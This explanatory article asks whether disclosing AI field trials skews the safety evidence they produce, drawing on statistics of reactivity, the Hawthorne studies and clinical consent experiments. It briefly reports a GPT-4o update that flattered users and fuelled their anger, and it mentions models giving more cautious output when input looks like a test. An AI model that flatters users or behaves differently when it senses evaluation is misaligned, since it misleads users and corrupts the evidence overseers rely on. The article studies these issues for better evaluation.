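# Whether disclosing AI field trials corrupts the safety evidence they produce

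## What an AI field trial is, and what disclosing it can mean

An AI field trial is the use of an AI system, or a changed version of one, under real conditions to learn how it performs and what harm it does. Software companies run field trials on chatbots, hospitals on diagnostic assistants, and car companies on self-driving vehicles. *Disclosure* means telling the people affected something about the trial. It can change how those people act, who agrees to take part and which faults they report. The harm that the trial measures may then differ from the harm in the *target condition*, the later, ordinary use that the developer wants to apply the results to.

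### Three trials

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and later described the update's testing, release and reversal in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff ran the new version on stored sets of test questions, and experts spent time talking to it. A small number of users then received it in an A/B test, which compares two live versions on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout to everyone took two days. By the following Sunday staff could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began restoring the old version the next day. To keep comparing versions after a rollout, a company can leave a small group of users, called a *holdback*, on the old one.

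OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not announce it. Other staged releases are public from the start. In September 2026 the company offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying subscribers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the purpose was to let businesses fix vulnerabilities first, so the early phase was a field trial only to the extent that OpenAI also used it to learn.

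Clinical assistants go through something more like a drug trial. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department of SHAKED, an assistant that combines several large language models (the technology behind chatbots). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant in their records software. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how often treatment failed within 14 days.

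In a field trial of automated vehicles, the company sends cars into ordinary traffic and records collisions, sudden braking and each time a human takes over. Unlike the passengers, the cyclists and pedestrians around the cars have not chosen to be involved, and some of them will not know that a computer is driving.

### How a field trial differs from a benchmark or a laboratory study

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score a model's output, usually one question and one answer at a time. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, say its biggest weakness is arguably that it leaves out how people use, interpret and act on the output. Realistic data alone do not fill that gap. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a medication-review system on real British patient records. The system flagged a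 problem in every patient who had one, but it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of the 277 patients. The test was retrospective, so no doctor acted on the system's output.

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers acted on the assistant's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert, the assistant's signal that something in the notes looked wrong or harmful, and rated 42 of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought 716 of those decisions were unjustified. The harm to patients depends on such decisions as well as on the model. Field trials are meant to capture these decisions, but disclosure can change them.

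Laboratory studies do include people, but the researchers set the conditions. The method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls "field testing" is a laboratory study in this sense. In the pilot that NIST (2025) reports, testers received set tasks, such as planning a meal around a dietary restriction, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. An earlier NIST document describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

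A *silent trial* comes closer to real use, because the system runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests it as an intermediate step before wider clinical deployment. European law has a narrower category than any of these, called "testing in real-world conditions". In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, such testing is temporary and does not count as placing the system on the market. OpenAI's update would probably fall outside this category because it changed a product the public was already using.

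### The parts of disclosure

A developer can reveal one fact about a trial and withhold another. Consider a patient whose doctor consults an AI. The patient might learn:

- that an AI is involved at all;
- that the AI is on trial, and so may be less reliable than an established tool;
- that the clinic keeps data, such as the notes and the AI's suggestions;
- which outcome the researchers measure, for instance whether the patient comes back unwell within 14 days;
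- who gets which version, and so whether this doctor has the AI or belongs to the comparison group;
- when the trial starts and ends.

Each fact allows a different reaction. A doctor who knows only that the clinic keeps data may write fuller notes. If she also knows the outcome the researchers measure and the 14-day limit, she can call her patients on day ten. A person's *awareness state* is what that person knows about the study, who gets which version, and how the researchers decided this. A doctor and patient can be in different awareness states during the same consultation.

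*General notice* tells people that trials take place, but not when or on what. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode can serve as general notice, because readers learn from it that the company tries new versions on a small number of users, but not whether they are among them. *Specific notice* tells people about a particular trial before or while it runs. Article 61 of the AI Act is a demanding example. Before a person joins a real-world test, the provider must explain the test's nature, objectives, conditions and expected duration, the person's right to refuse or leave, and how to have the AI's decision reversed or disregarded. The list does not include whether the person is in the AI group or the comparison group.

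People can also become aware of a trial without any notice. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini who reported occasionally chatting with a model obviously different from their usual one. It is probably more common for a person to click past a notice and learn nothing from it.

### Who may react

Users are only one of the groups whose behaviour can change. The table gives one plausible reaction for each.

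| Who | What they might do on learning of the trial | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Report faults that they would otherwise shrug off | Rises |
| Staff who operate the system | Double-check its output while the trial lasts | Falls |
| Bystanders | Step in front of an automated car to see whether it brakes | Rises |
| People seeking to misuse it | Wait until the trial and its extra monitoring end | Falls |
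| The developer | Put engineers on call to catch faults early | Falls |
| The AI model | Produce more cautious output when the input looks like a test | Falls |

The last row depends on *evaluation awareness*, an AI model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In most rows, the effect could also be the reverse. A user who hears that a system is experimental may check its answers and so avoid harm, and an attacker may hurry to find a weakness before the developer repairs it. Disclosure therefore doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. Extra reporting in the users' row raises the count without changing the actual harm, whereas a pedestrian in the bystanders' row who tests the brakes may get hurt.

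Examples of extra effort by the people running a trial are easy to find. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same Kenyan assistant, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. It reports that those results required active deployment to encourage clinicians to use the tool. A clinic that only installs the software may see less benefit. The encouragement did not depend on what patients knew, so keeping the trial secret from them would not have closed this gap between the trial and the target condition.

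### Three kinds of safety evidence

*Safety evidence* means the data people use to judge harm. Its simplest form is an incident rate, the number of harmful events per patient, per mile or per conversation. Developers and regulators need incident rates to decide whether a system is safe enough to release or keep in use, and they need a rule for what counts as an incident. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths), and an independent review found that the AI had caused none of them.

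Comparing harm between versions informs a different decision, whether to launch the new version, keep the old one or go back to it. In the Kenya trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction. If knowing about the trial had made every clinical officer more careful, both failure rates would be lower than in ordinary practice. The difference between them would still be sound if awareness had shifted both groups equally, a property called *separability*.

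A trial can also reveal a failure nobody had looked for, and such findings determine what developers repair and what they test for next. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the A/B results looked good. It started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback. A few clear cases can be enough to reveal such a failure, so a shift in the averages matters less than whether people still behave in ways that expose it. OpenAI concluded from the episode that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users might well have asked for less of it if they had believed that researchers were reading their conversations.

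### Reactivity and unobtrusive measures

*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is studying or measuring it. The Hawthorne studies of the 1920s are the famous example. The section *Nonreactive* in Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* gives a simpler one. People can be more generous in laboratory studies than in field studies because they are very aware of being observed in the laboratory.

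The classic treatment is *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), by Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest. It criticizes social science for relying mostly on interviews and questionnaires, which intrude on the setting they are meant to describe, create attitudes as well as measure them, and reach only people who are accessible and willing to cooperate. These methods also draw people into unusual roles. *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) quotes the book's rule that validity falls as a person's role in the study moves away from their usual one.

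Webb and colleagues objected mainly to using interviews alone. Every method has some bias, so they wanted researchers to check each method against others with different weaknesses. NIST's pilot shows why that is sensible. Field testers' questionnaire answers gave the meal-planning application a risk score of 2.03 out of 10, while expert annotators' labels for the field-test dialogues gave it 3.56. For an application that was supposed to avoid television spoilers, the testers' score was the higher one, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the annotators. The two scores are based on different questions, so the gaps do not prove that the testers were wrong, but a reader with only one score would have formed a different impression of the risk depending on which score it was.

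An *unobtrusive measure* is one that a researcher takes without the person being aware of it at the time. Webb and colleagues sorted such measures by where the data come from. Physical traces are either wear or deposits. As an example of wear, Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry had to replace the floor tiles around its hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. As an example of deposits, one investigator estimated whisky drinking in an officially "dry" town by counting empty bottles in ashcans. Archives are records kept for another purpose, such as sales figures, court records or letters. Library loans, for example, showed that fiction borrowing dropped after television arrived but nonfiction borrowing did not. In simple observation, the researcher watches without interfering, for example by noting that a circle of seated children draws tighter during a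 ghost story. In contrived settings, the researcher arranges part of the scene or hides the equipment. Webb and colleagues' chapter on these methods also covers entrapment and observers who intervene.

AI trials have close equivalents. A chatbot's conversation logs are a sort of archive, and an unannounced A/B test is a contrived setting, since the company changes something and records what people do. The logs also share the weaknesses of other archives. Araujo and Neijens repeat the book's warning that archives suffer from selective deposit, where some events never enter the record, and selective survival, where some records disappear. A log may show that a chatbot gave bad advice about a medicine but not whether anyone followed it. Trochim also points out in *Unobtrusive Measures* that a researcher who collects information without a person's knowledge is not using informed consent.

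### Effects that resemble reactivity

Several other effects can change a trial's results in the same way, but they need different remedies. A *demand effect* is a special case of reactivity in which people change their behaviour to fit what they think the researcher wants. For example, a tester who guesses that a company is looking for dangerous answers may coax the chatbot until it produces one. For this to happen, the tester must have some belief about the trial's aim, beyond knowing that the trial exists, so a company might prevent the effect by disclosing the trial but not its hypothesis.

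Expectancy works through people's beliefs about the system. A nurse who has heard that an AI is highly accurate may skip a check and miss a mistake it made, even with no researcher present. If nurses will hold the same belief in ordinary use, researchers should count the missed mistake in the harm estimate, not adjust for it.

Novelty effects come from a system being new, and they fade. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that the emergency department integrated SHAKED safely but that clinicians used it steadily less over four weeks. Fading novelty would explain the decline, but so would a poor fit with the work or a loss of trust. Running the trial for longer might remove a novelty effect, but keeping it secret would not.

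*Consent selection* is the difference between the people who agree to take part and everyone the system will affect. It changes who is in the data even if nobody's behaviour changes. In Kenya, 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) declined. The researchers excluded another 570 patients, more than had declined, because the clinical officer who saw them had not consented. Opt-in tests probably select much more strongly. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase for users interested in giving it direct feedback, who may differ from the users who ask a chatbot for personal advice late at night.

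## Theory: when knowing about a trial biases the result

Disclosing a trial can ruin one kind of safety evidence and leave another intact, depending on how the disclosure changes the outcome under each version of the system.

### The bias in a rate and the bias in a comparison

Let the outcome Y(t, s) be 1 if a chatbot session ends in an incident and 0 if it does not. The system version is t (0 for the old one, 1 for the new one), and s is 1 if the user knows about the study and 0 if not. Each session has four potential outcomes, but researchers can observe only one, since the same session cannot happen both with and without notice. They therefore work with averages over many sessions. For example, E[Y(1,0)] is the new version's incident rate when users do not know about the study.

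Suppose for now that this unaware use is the target condition. If the company tells everybody about the trial, the bias in the new version's harm rate is

E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(1,0)].

The company may care more about whether the new version is safer than the old one. It then wants to know E[Y(1,0)] − E[Y(0,0)], but what it measures is E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,1)]. Subtracting the wanted quantity from the measured one and rearranging gives the bias in the comparison:

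(E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(1,0)]) − (E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(0,0)]).

This is the bias in the new version's rate minus the bias in the old version's rate. The two cancel if separability holds.

In *RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects*, Hnilo (2026) splits the outcome into three parts, f(t) + g(s) + h(t, s). The first depends only on the treatment, the second only on awareness, and the third is the effect of the two in combination. Outcomes are separable if h is always zero. In that case, disclosing the trial shifts the rate under every treatment by the same amount, g(1) − g(0), which cancels when the rates are compared. Each rate is still off by that amount, and running the trial on more sessions won't correct it, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

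Biostatisticians have reached the same result for medical trials. In *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024) study "trial engagement effects", which are effects of taking part that do not come through the treatment. They can arise from awareness of the trial, extra medical care, or regular contact with researchers that keeps patients taking their medicine. The paper proves that if participation and treatment do not interact, trial data can identify the average effect of a treatment in usual care, but not the average outcome under each treatment. The proof also requires trial participants to resemble the target population once researchers adjust for measured characteristics. This can fail if people who consent differ from those who decline in ways that were not measured. The no-interaction condition only has to hold on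 average. In an AI trial, one user may become careful and another reckless, as long as the average shift in outcomes is the same under both versions of the system.

*Comparing randomized trials* (Chiu and Dahabreh, 2026) extends the argument to two separate trials of the same treatment. Even after adjustment for differences between participants, the trials' results can differ because they were run differently. This cannot happen if taking part has no effect of its own, has the same effect in both trials, or has an effect that differs between trials but does not interact with treatment. A company that announces its trial in one country but not in another cannot assume the effect is the same in both, so it needs the third condition unless the announcement changes nothing.

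Separability keeps the comparison unbiased only if both groups are equally aware of the trial. Suppose the company notifies only the users who receive the new version, as it might naturally do. It then compares E[Y(1,1)] with E[Y(0,0)], and the comparison includes the full bias in the new version's rate.

### A worked example

The table gives incidents per 10,000 sessions. The numbers are invented, and the top row is the truth about unaware use.

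| | Old version | New version | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 60 | 40 | −20 | 0.67 |
| Notice, additive shift | 45 | 25 | −20 | 0.56 |
| Notice, proportional shift | 45 | 30 | −15 | 0.67 |
| Notice, not separable on either scale | 50 | 25 | −25 | 0.50 |

An additive shift could arise if pranks that work on either version cause 15 incidents in every 10,000 sessions, and users stop the pranks once they know somebody is watching. A proportional shift could arise if notice makes users check answers, which prevents a quarter of the incidents with each version. In the bottom row, users distrust the new version because it is new and check it more carefully, so notice prevents 15 incidents with the new version and 10 with the old.

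Suppose the company will launch the new version only if it causes no more than 30 incidents per 10,000 sessions. The true rate is 40, so the version should fail. With notice, the measured rates in the three cases are 25, 30 and 25, so the version passes every time. In the additive case, the company would expect 2,500 incidents in its first million ordinary sessions but get 4,000.

A company that only had to choose between the two versions would still choose correctly in every row, but only because of the numbers used here. Suppose the new version really causes 70 incidents and the old one causes 60. If staff who know about the trial double-check only the new version's output and reduce its incidents to 45, the more dangerous version looks safer.

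Hnilo defines separability in terms of the difference between the rates, so the proportional case violates it even though the ratio is unchanged. Notice can almost never preserve both the difference and the ratio. Write *a* and *b* for the old and new versions' rates without notice, and *a′* and *b′* for their rates with it. If the ratio is unchanged, then *b′* − *a′* = (*b* − *a*) × *a′*/*a*. This equals *b* − *a* only if *a′* = *a*, meaning notice has no effect on the old version, or *b* = *a*, meaning the versions are equally harmful without notice. Ung and colleagues make the same point and conclude that investigators have to use background knowledge to decide on which scale, if any, to assume no interaction.

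The choice matters because a company can use it to recover the new version's rate. The company often knows the old version's rate from ordinary use before the trial, here 60. If the shift is additive, it can subtract the measured difference of 20 and correctly get 40. If the shift is proportional, it can multiply 60 by the measured ratio of two thirds and again get 40. Using the ratio when the shift was additive gives 33. Neither method works in the bottom row, where the difference gives 35 and the ratio gives 30, which would just pass the limit.

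Other trials can provide evidence on whether there is an interaction. Ung and colleagues give the example of a statin trial whose doctors control blood pressure better than ordinary doctors do, which might change how much the statin helps. HOPE-3, a trial with over 12,000 participants, randomised both a statin and blood-pressure drugs and found no strong evidence that they interact on the relative scale. That makes it more reasonable to apply the statin trial's result to ordinary practice, although tests for interaction are often imprecise.

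Developers of AI systems rarely have a trial like HOPE-3 to consult, and there are reasons to expect the effect of notice to depend on the version being tested. Careful users can catch a wrong date or dose more easily than they can catch flattery. If a new version makes fewer factual errors but flatters more, notice will prevent more of the old version's incidents than of the new one's. The trial would then make the new version look worse relative to the old one than it is in ordinary use. Assuming separability is safer when the two versions fail in similar ways and users cannot tell which one they have.

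### When notice changes reporting

The numbers so far have covered all incidents, reported or not. Many trials count only reported incidents, and disclosing a trial can change both the amount of harm and the share of incidents that people report.

Suppose, as before, that the new version causes 40 true incidents per 10,000 sessions. If users report 30% of them, the company records 12. If telling users about the trial makes them more careful, true incidents might fall to 30. But if it also reminds them that reports are welcome, and they now report 60%, the company records 18 incidents, which is 50% more than before even though true incidents fell by 25%.

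If notice has the same effect on reporting for both versions, it changes the difference between their recorded incidents but not the ratio. With the proportional shift from the table, recorded incidents rise from 18 (30% of 60) to 27 (60% of 45) for the old version, and from 12 to 18 for the new one. The new version has two thirds as many either way, but the gap grows from 6 to 9. If people are more likely to report faults in something they know is experimental, notice distorts the ratio too.

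Before-and-after comparisons are worse. Suppose the company runs the new version with notice and compares it with last year's figures for the old version, run without notice. It finds 18 recorded incidents in both periods and concludes that nothing has improved, although true incidents have halved from 60 to 30. A third of that improvement is due to the notice and would disappear if the notice were withdrawn. To distinguish changes in harm from changes in reporting, the company needs a count that does not depend on users' reports.

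The extra reports do, however, help with finding new kinds of failure. Eighteen descriptions of things going wrong are more useful than twelve to an engineer who wants to know what to repair, even if they are weak evidence of how often failures happen.

### Hnilo's soil-testing experiment

A single variable s treats awareness as all or nothing. Hnilo divides a person's awareness state into three components, each of which is either on or off:

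- *a*, whether the person knows that there are different groups and which one she is in;
- *k*, whether she understands how the researchers assigned people to groups;
- *s*, whether she knows that she is in a study, or more generally that somebody is watching her.

With the treatment *t*, this gives sixteen potential outcomes instead of four. The Hawthorne effect is a response to *s*. The "John Henry effect", in which people who miss out on a treatment work harder to make up for it, is a response to *a*. In an AI trial, a doctor who learns that her colleagues have an AI assistant and she does not might also work harder, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

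Hnilo's experiment varied *k*. It took place in 2025 in Raichur, a farming district in Karnataka, India, and the treatment was a soil-quality test with fertiliser recommendations and a subsidy for farm supplies. Hnilo randomly assigned 108 villages, with about 1,670 farmers, to four arms. In 39 villages, farmers drew balls from a closed bag in a public lottery, and those who drew green got the treatment. In another 39, a surveyor read out the names of the selected farmers and explained that an office computer had picked them at random. Between a third and 40% of the farmers in these two arms got the treatment. In 15 other villages every farmer got it, and in the last 15 no farmer got it or heard of it.

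Farmers in the lottery and computer arms learned in public who was in which group, so *a* was the same for both arms. They also knew they were in a study, so *s* was the same too. Hnilo left a gap between assignment in April and delivery of the test results in the second half of June. A survey during the gap could measure reactions to the assignment itself, and another in July measured outcomes after delivery.

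In July, treated farmers in the lottery villages scored about 0.12 standard deviations below the control farmers there on an index of farming knowledge and interest in soil testing. In the computer villages, the effect was close to zero (0.035 above the controls). The gap of 0.154 between the two effects is significant only at the 10% level. A joint test on the three farming-related indices gives stronger evidence of a difference (p = 0.006, or 0.022 with a more cautious method suited to a small number of village clusters). Across all seven indices, which include risk aversion and well-being, the difference is not significant under the more cautious method (p = 0.21).

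The soil test probably did not lower farmers' knowledge. Treated farmers scored only 0.02 lower with the lottery than with the computer, while control farmers scored 0.135 higher. In the notation used above, the bias in the comparison is −0.02 − 0.135, or about −0.154 using unrounded figures, and nearly all of it comes from the control farmers. They had something to learn from because the researchers gave every farmer in these villages the average soil results. Even before anyone received a test result, control farmers in the lottery arm differed from those in the computer arm in farm practices, financial management and how much they credited their own efforts for their success, while the treated groups in the two arms differed on hardly anything.

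Hnilo also proposes formal tests of whether the treatment effect is separable from the assignment effect. The paper's introduction describes the two as separable, but a later section concludes that they are not. One test adds the treatment effects in the two arms and subtracts the gap between treated farmers in the computer arm and controls in the lottery arm. The result cannot be negative if outcomes are separable and neither the treatment nor greater awareness lowers them. This test does not reject separability for any of the seven indices. A companion test instead subtracts the gap between treated farmers in the lottery arm and controls in the computer arm, and it rejects separability for three indices: knowledge, well-being and social networks.

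These rejections are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the terms in the companion test cancel, leaving only the average for treated farmers in the computer arm minus the average for controls in the lottery arm. (Two indices, neither of them among the three, use absolute values and do not simplify this way.) The result is negative whenever the lottery moved the controls by more than the soil test moved the treated. A negative result contradicts separability only if the treatment has at least as large an effect as awareness, which Hnilo assumes for this test. That assumption is doubtful for the knowledge index, since the soil test had almost no effect in the computer villages. A direct estimate of the bias in the comparison does not need the assumption. For knowledge, that estimate is the −0.154 already given, which suggests an interaction but is not conclusive.

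The experiment has other limits. Only 701 of the 1,197 farmers in the lottery and computer arms completed all three surveys, and more people dropped out of the lottery arm before the second one. Few farmers understood the procedure even after seeing it. About 20% in the lottery arm could explain it perfectly at the end, so the arms may have differed more in what farmers saw than in what they understood. The most important limit is that every farmer knew about the study, so the experiment does not measure the effect of disclosing a trial that researchers could have kept secret. It does show that a comparison group can react to the way researchers run a trial. A company that tells its holdback users that others are getting something new should not assume they behave as they would if the new version did not exist.

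### Whether the unaware state is the right target

Everything above treated E[Y(1,0)], the rate among people unaware of any study, as the truth, which is sometimes the wrong choice. Ung and colleagues distinguish a treatment's effect in usual care from its effect when accompanied by all the relevant trial activities. They consider the second arguably less interesting, because those activities may not be available outside the trial. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025), which concerns two medicines for opioid addiction, notes that trials may pay patients and schedule follow-up visits differently from ordinary clinics. Researchers who ignore these differences are in effect assuming either that the activities have no effect or that they will continue after the trial, and both assumptions may be unrealistic.

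Disclosure differs from nurses' visits in that it costs little to continue. If the chatbot will carry a label saying that it is an AI, or if users will know that the company monitors conversations for safety, then people in ordinary use will be partly aware as well. The bias in the rate then becomes

E[Y(1, trial)] − E[Y(1, later use)],

where the second entry in each bracket is what people know at that time. A secret trial can have this bias just as an open one can.

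In the additive case, full notice lowers the new version's rate from 40 to 25. Full notice tells people that the system is an AI and that it is on trial, but only the AI label will remain after launch. If the label accounts for 5 of the 15 prevented incidents, the rate in labelled use will be 35. The version then wrongly passes the open trial, where the limit is 30, and rightly fails a secret trial without the label. If the label accounts for 12 of the 15, the later rate will be 28. The secret trial then keeps a sufficiently safe version off the market, while the version rightly passes the open trial, which has an error of only 3. In both cases, the most accurate trial would show people only the label, but whether a company may do that is an ethical and legal question.

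In some trials, participants cannot be kept from knowing that they are using AI. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running "human uplift studies", which measure how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Nearly all of these studies were randomised trials comparing a group that had access to a language model with a group that did not. The experts said that it is often infeasible to blind participants to the treatment. Patients in a drug trial can be given an identical sugar pill, but people using a chatbot have to type to it and read its replies, so they know they have it. The results may therefore reflect what people expect of AI as well as what the system can do. Researchers can still blind the people who score the results or analyse the data, but this does not remove the effect of the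 users' own expectations.

This difficulty is greatest when a trial compares AI with no AI. When a trial compares two versions of the same chatbot, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did, the company can disclose the trial without telling users which version they have. A large change in the chatbot's manner may still reveal which one they have.

Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should treat expectation as a flaw to minimise or as an integral part of realistic AI use. The answer depends on what the researchers want to learn. Expectation is a confound if they want to know what a model can contribute by itself, perhaps to compare it with another company's model. To predict harm after launch, they should remove only the expectations that the trial itself created. For example, a user who distrusts a chatbot because a consent form called it experimental may stop distrusting it once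 there is no form.

Expectations do not always change results. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that people who believed an AI was supporting a computer input device expected to perform better with it, but their performance did not measurably improve. That may be because they already knew such devices well. Some other experiments have found effects on performance, so researchers cannot assume that expectations will or will not change a result. The interviews offer practitioners' judgements, not an estimate of the effect's size, and only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company.

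What researchers are trying to measure can also change during a study. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that safety decisions often depend on how well people would use a model a few years after launch, when they are much better at working with AI, whereas studies measure how well people use it today. Users' awareness may also change over time. Users who read a warning carefully in the first week of a trial may no longer notice it by the tenth, and if the warning stays after launch, the tenth week is the better guide to ordinary use.

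## What studies outside AI show about people who know they are watched

People who know they are being studied sometimes behave very differently and sometimes do not change at all. Most of the evidence comes from health care, where researchers have compared watched and unwatched staff and varied how much attention patients receive. The best-known evidence comes from a factory, but it is weak.

### The Hawthorne studies

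Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago varied the lighting in three departments where women assembled telephone relays and wound coils of wire. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that the pattern described in textbooks was fictional. Textbooks say that output rose after every change, even when the room became dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data before, and most scholars had believed that no copy survived.

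Staff changed the lighting on Sundays, when the plant was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, and just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because it was typically very low on Saturdays.

In the first year, output in all three rooms rose to roughly 10% above its starting level, then fell back after the experiments stopped for the summer. The second round makes a Hawthorne effect a less convincing explanation for this pattern. The engineers changed the lighting in only one room, and output there peaked about 20% above the starting level, but it also rose substantially in the other two rooms and fell in all three the following summer.

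Levitt and List did find weaker signs of an effect. After adjusting for weather, light and long-term trends, they found that output was 3–4% higher while experiments were running than before they began. This difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year. The workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which they knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a change of one standard deviation in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

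A company could easily misread an AI trial in the same way. If it announces a trial of a tutoring chatbot in June and then receives fewer complaints, the drop may be due to users being more careful after the announcement, or to the start of the school holidays.

### Experiments on attention, consent and surveys

Random assignment keeps seasons and trends from biasing a comparison, because they affect every group alike. In *The Hawthorne Effect* (2007), McCarney, Warner and colleagues used it to vary how much attention people received within a trial. The trial compared the plant extract Ginkgo biloba with a placebo in 176 people with mild to moderate dementia in and around London. A second random draw gave half of them intensive follow-up, with full assessments at home at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a shorter assessment at the start and a full one only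 at six months.

After six months, the intensive group scored two points better on a 70-point test of cognition (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). Trials of cholinesterase inhibitors, a common type of dementia drug, have reported benefits of about the same size. But the intensive group rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower on a scale from 13 to 52, while their carers' ratings showed no difference.

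McCarney and colleagues doubt that the visits improved anyone's cognition. Practice may have raised the scores, although the researchers used a different word list each time. People who got to know the researchers may also have admitted more of their problems, which would have lowered the quality-of-life ratings. Researchers running a safety trial who relied on only one of these measures would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

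Everyone in this experiment knew about the trial, so it measured the effect of extra attention, not disclosure. The researchers found no interaction between follow-up and treatment, as separability requires. This is only mildly reassuring, because ginkgo showed no benefit and a trial this size could easily miss a modest interaction.

*A randomised clinical trial of the effect of informed consent* (1994) comes much closer to testing disclosure itself. Researchers randomly chose which of 49 patients with mild or moderate cancer pain to tell about the study. Each patient received one dose of the painkiller naproxen and one of placebo, on separate occasions, and rated their pain for three hours after each. Informed patients got more relief than uninformed ones from both naproxen and placebo (p = 0.012).

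Disclosure therefore shifted the result under each treatment. It may also have distorted the comparison between them, because the gap between naproxen and placebo was somewhat larger among the uninformed patients (p = 0.08). If so, a trial that informed everybody would make naproxen look less useful than a secret trial would. The secret trial wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, since patients in ordinary care usually know they are taking a painkiller.

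Refusals weakened this experiment. Six of the 24 patients in the informed group declined to take part, so the remaining 18 were all willing to join a study, while the 25 uninformed patients probably included some who would have refused. This selection could explain part of the difference in pain relief, but the sample is too small to tell how much.

*Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, a pilot trial with depressed inpatients, compared full informed consent with simpler consent before the patients took an openly labelled placebo for one night. It concluded that informed consent does not necessarily produce a nocebo effect, which is harm caused by expecting harm. But every patient knew about the study, so the trial compared more and less detailed disclosure without testing what happens when patients are told nothing.

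A questionnaire can change people's behaviour even when they don't know they will be observed again. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field studies in which researchers randomly chose whom to survey about health or household finances, then measured behaviour without relying on self-reports. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in two studies of small loans.

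In one of the insurance experiments, held in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take up insurance, even when the offer came several months later. A wish to please the researchers is an unlikely cause, according to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, because the households had no further contact with the interviewers and at most six of the hundreds of questions dealt with insurance. Zwane and colleagues suspect that the survey reminded people of insurance, which they had neglected, whereas borrowing may already have been on their minds.

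In one of the health experiments, frequent surveys about diarrhoea distorted the estimated benefit of cleaner water sources. If regular questions prompt households to treat their water, a cleaner source can prevent less illness. An AI trial that asks users every day whether the chatbot has misled them could have the same problem, because the question may prompt them to check its answers.

People may react less to learning the researchers' hypothesis than to knowing they are watched. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told some online survey respondents what the researchers expected to find, and on average this did not change the results. But a nurse whose employer is running the trial has more reason to care what the researchers want than an anonymous survey respondent does.

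### The average across studies

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies that set out to measure this effect, 18 of them in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of it, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to detect it. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes had a combined odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of people normally show a behaviour, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 54%.

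That average is a poor guide to any particular trial because the results varied widely. By the usual statistical measure, chance does not explain 93% of the variation between the 14 results. The randomised trials alone give an odds ratio of 1.06, which is compatible with no effect, while the eight studies of people who were under observation or knew about the research give 1.21. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that researchers should stop using the term without qualification. They proposed the broader term "research participation effects", which also covers effects on people from recruitment onwards, before data collection starts.

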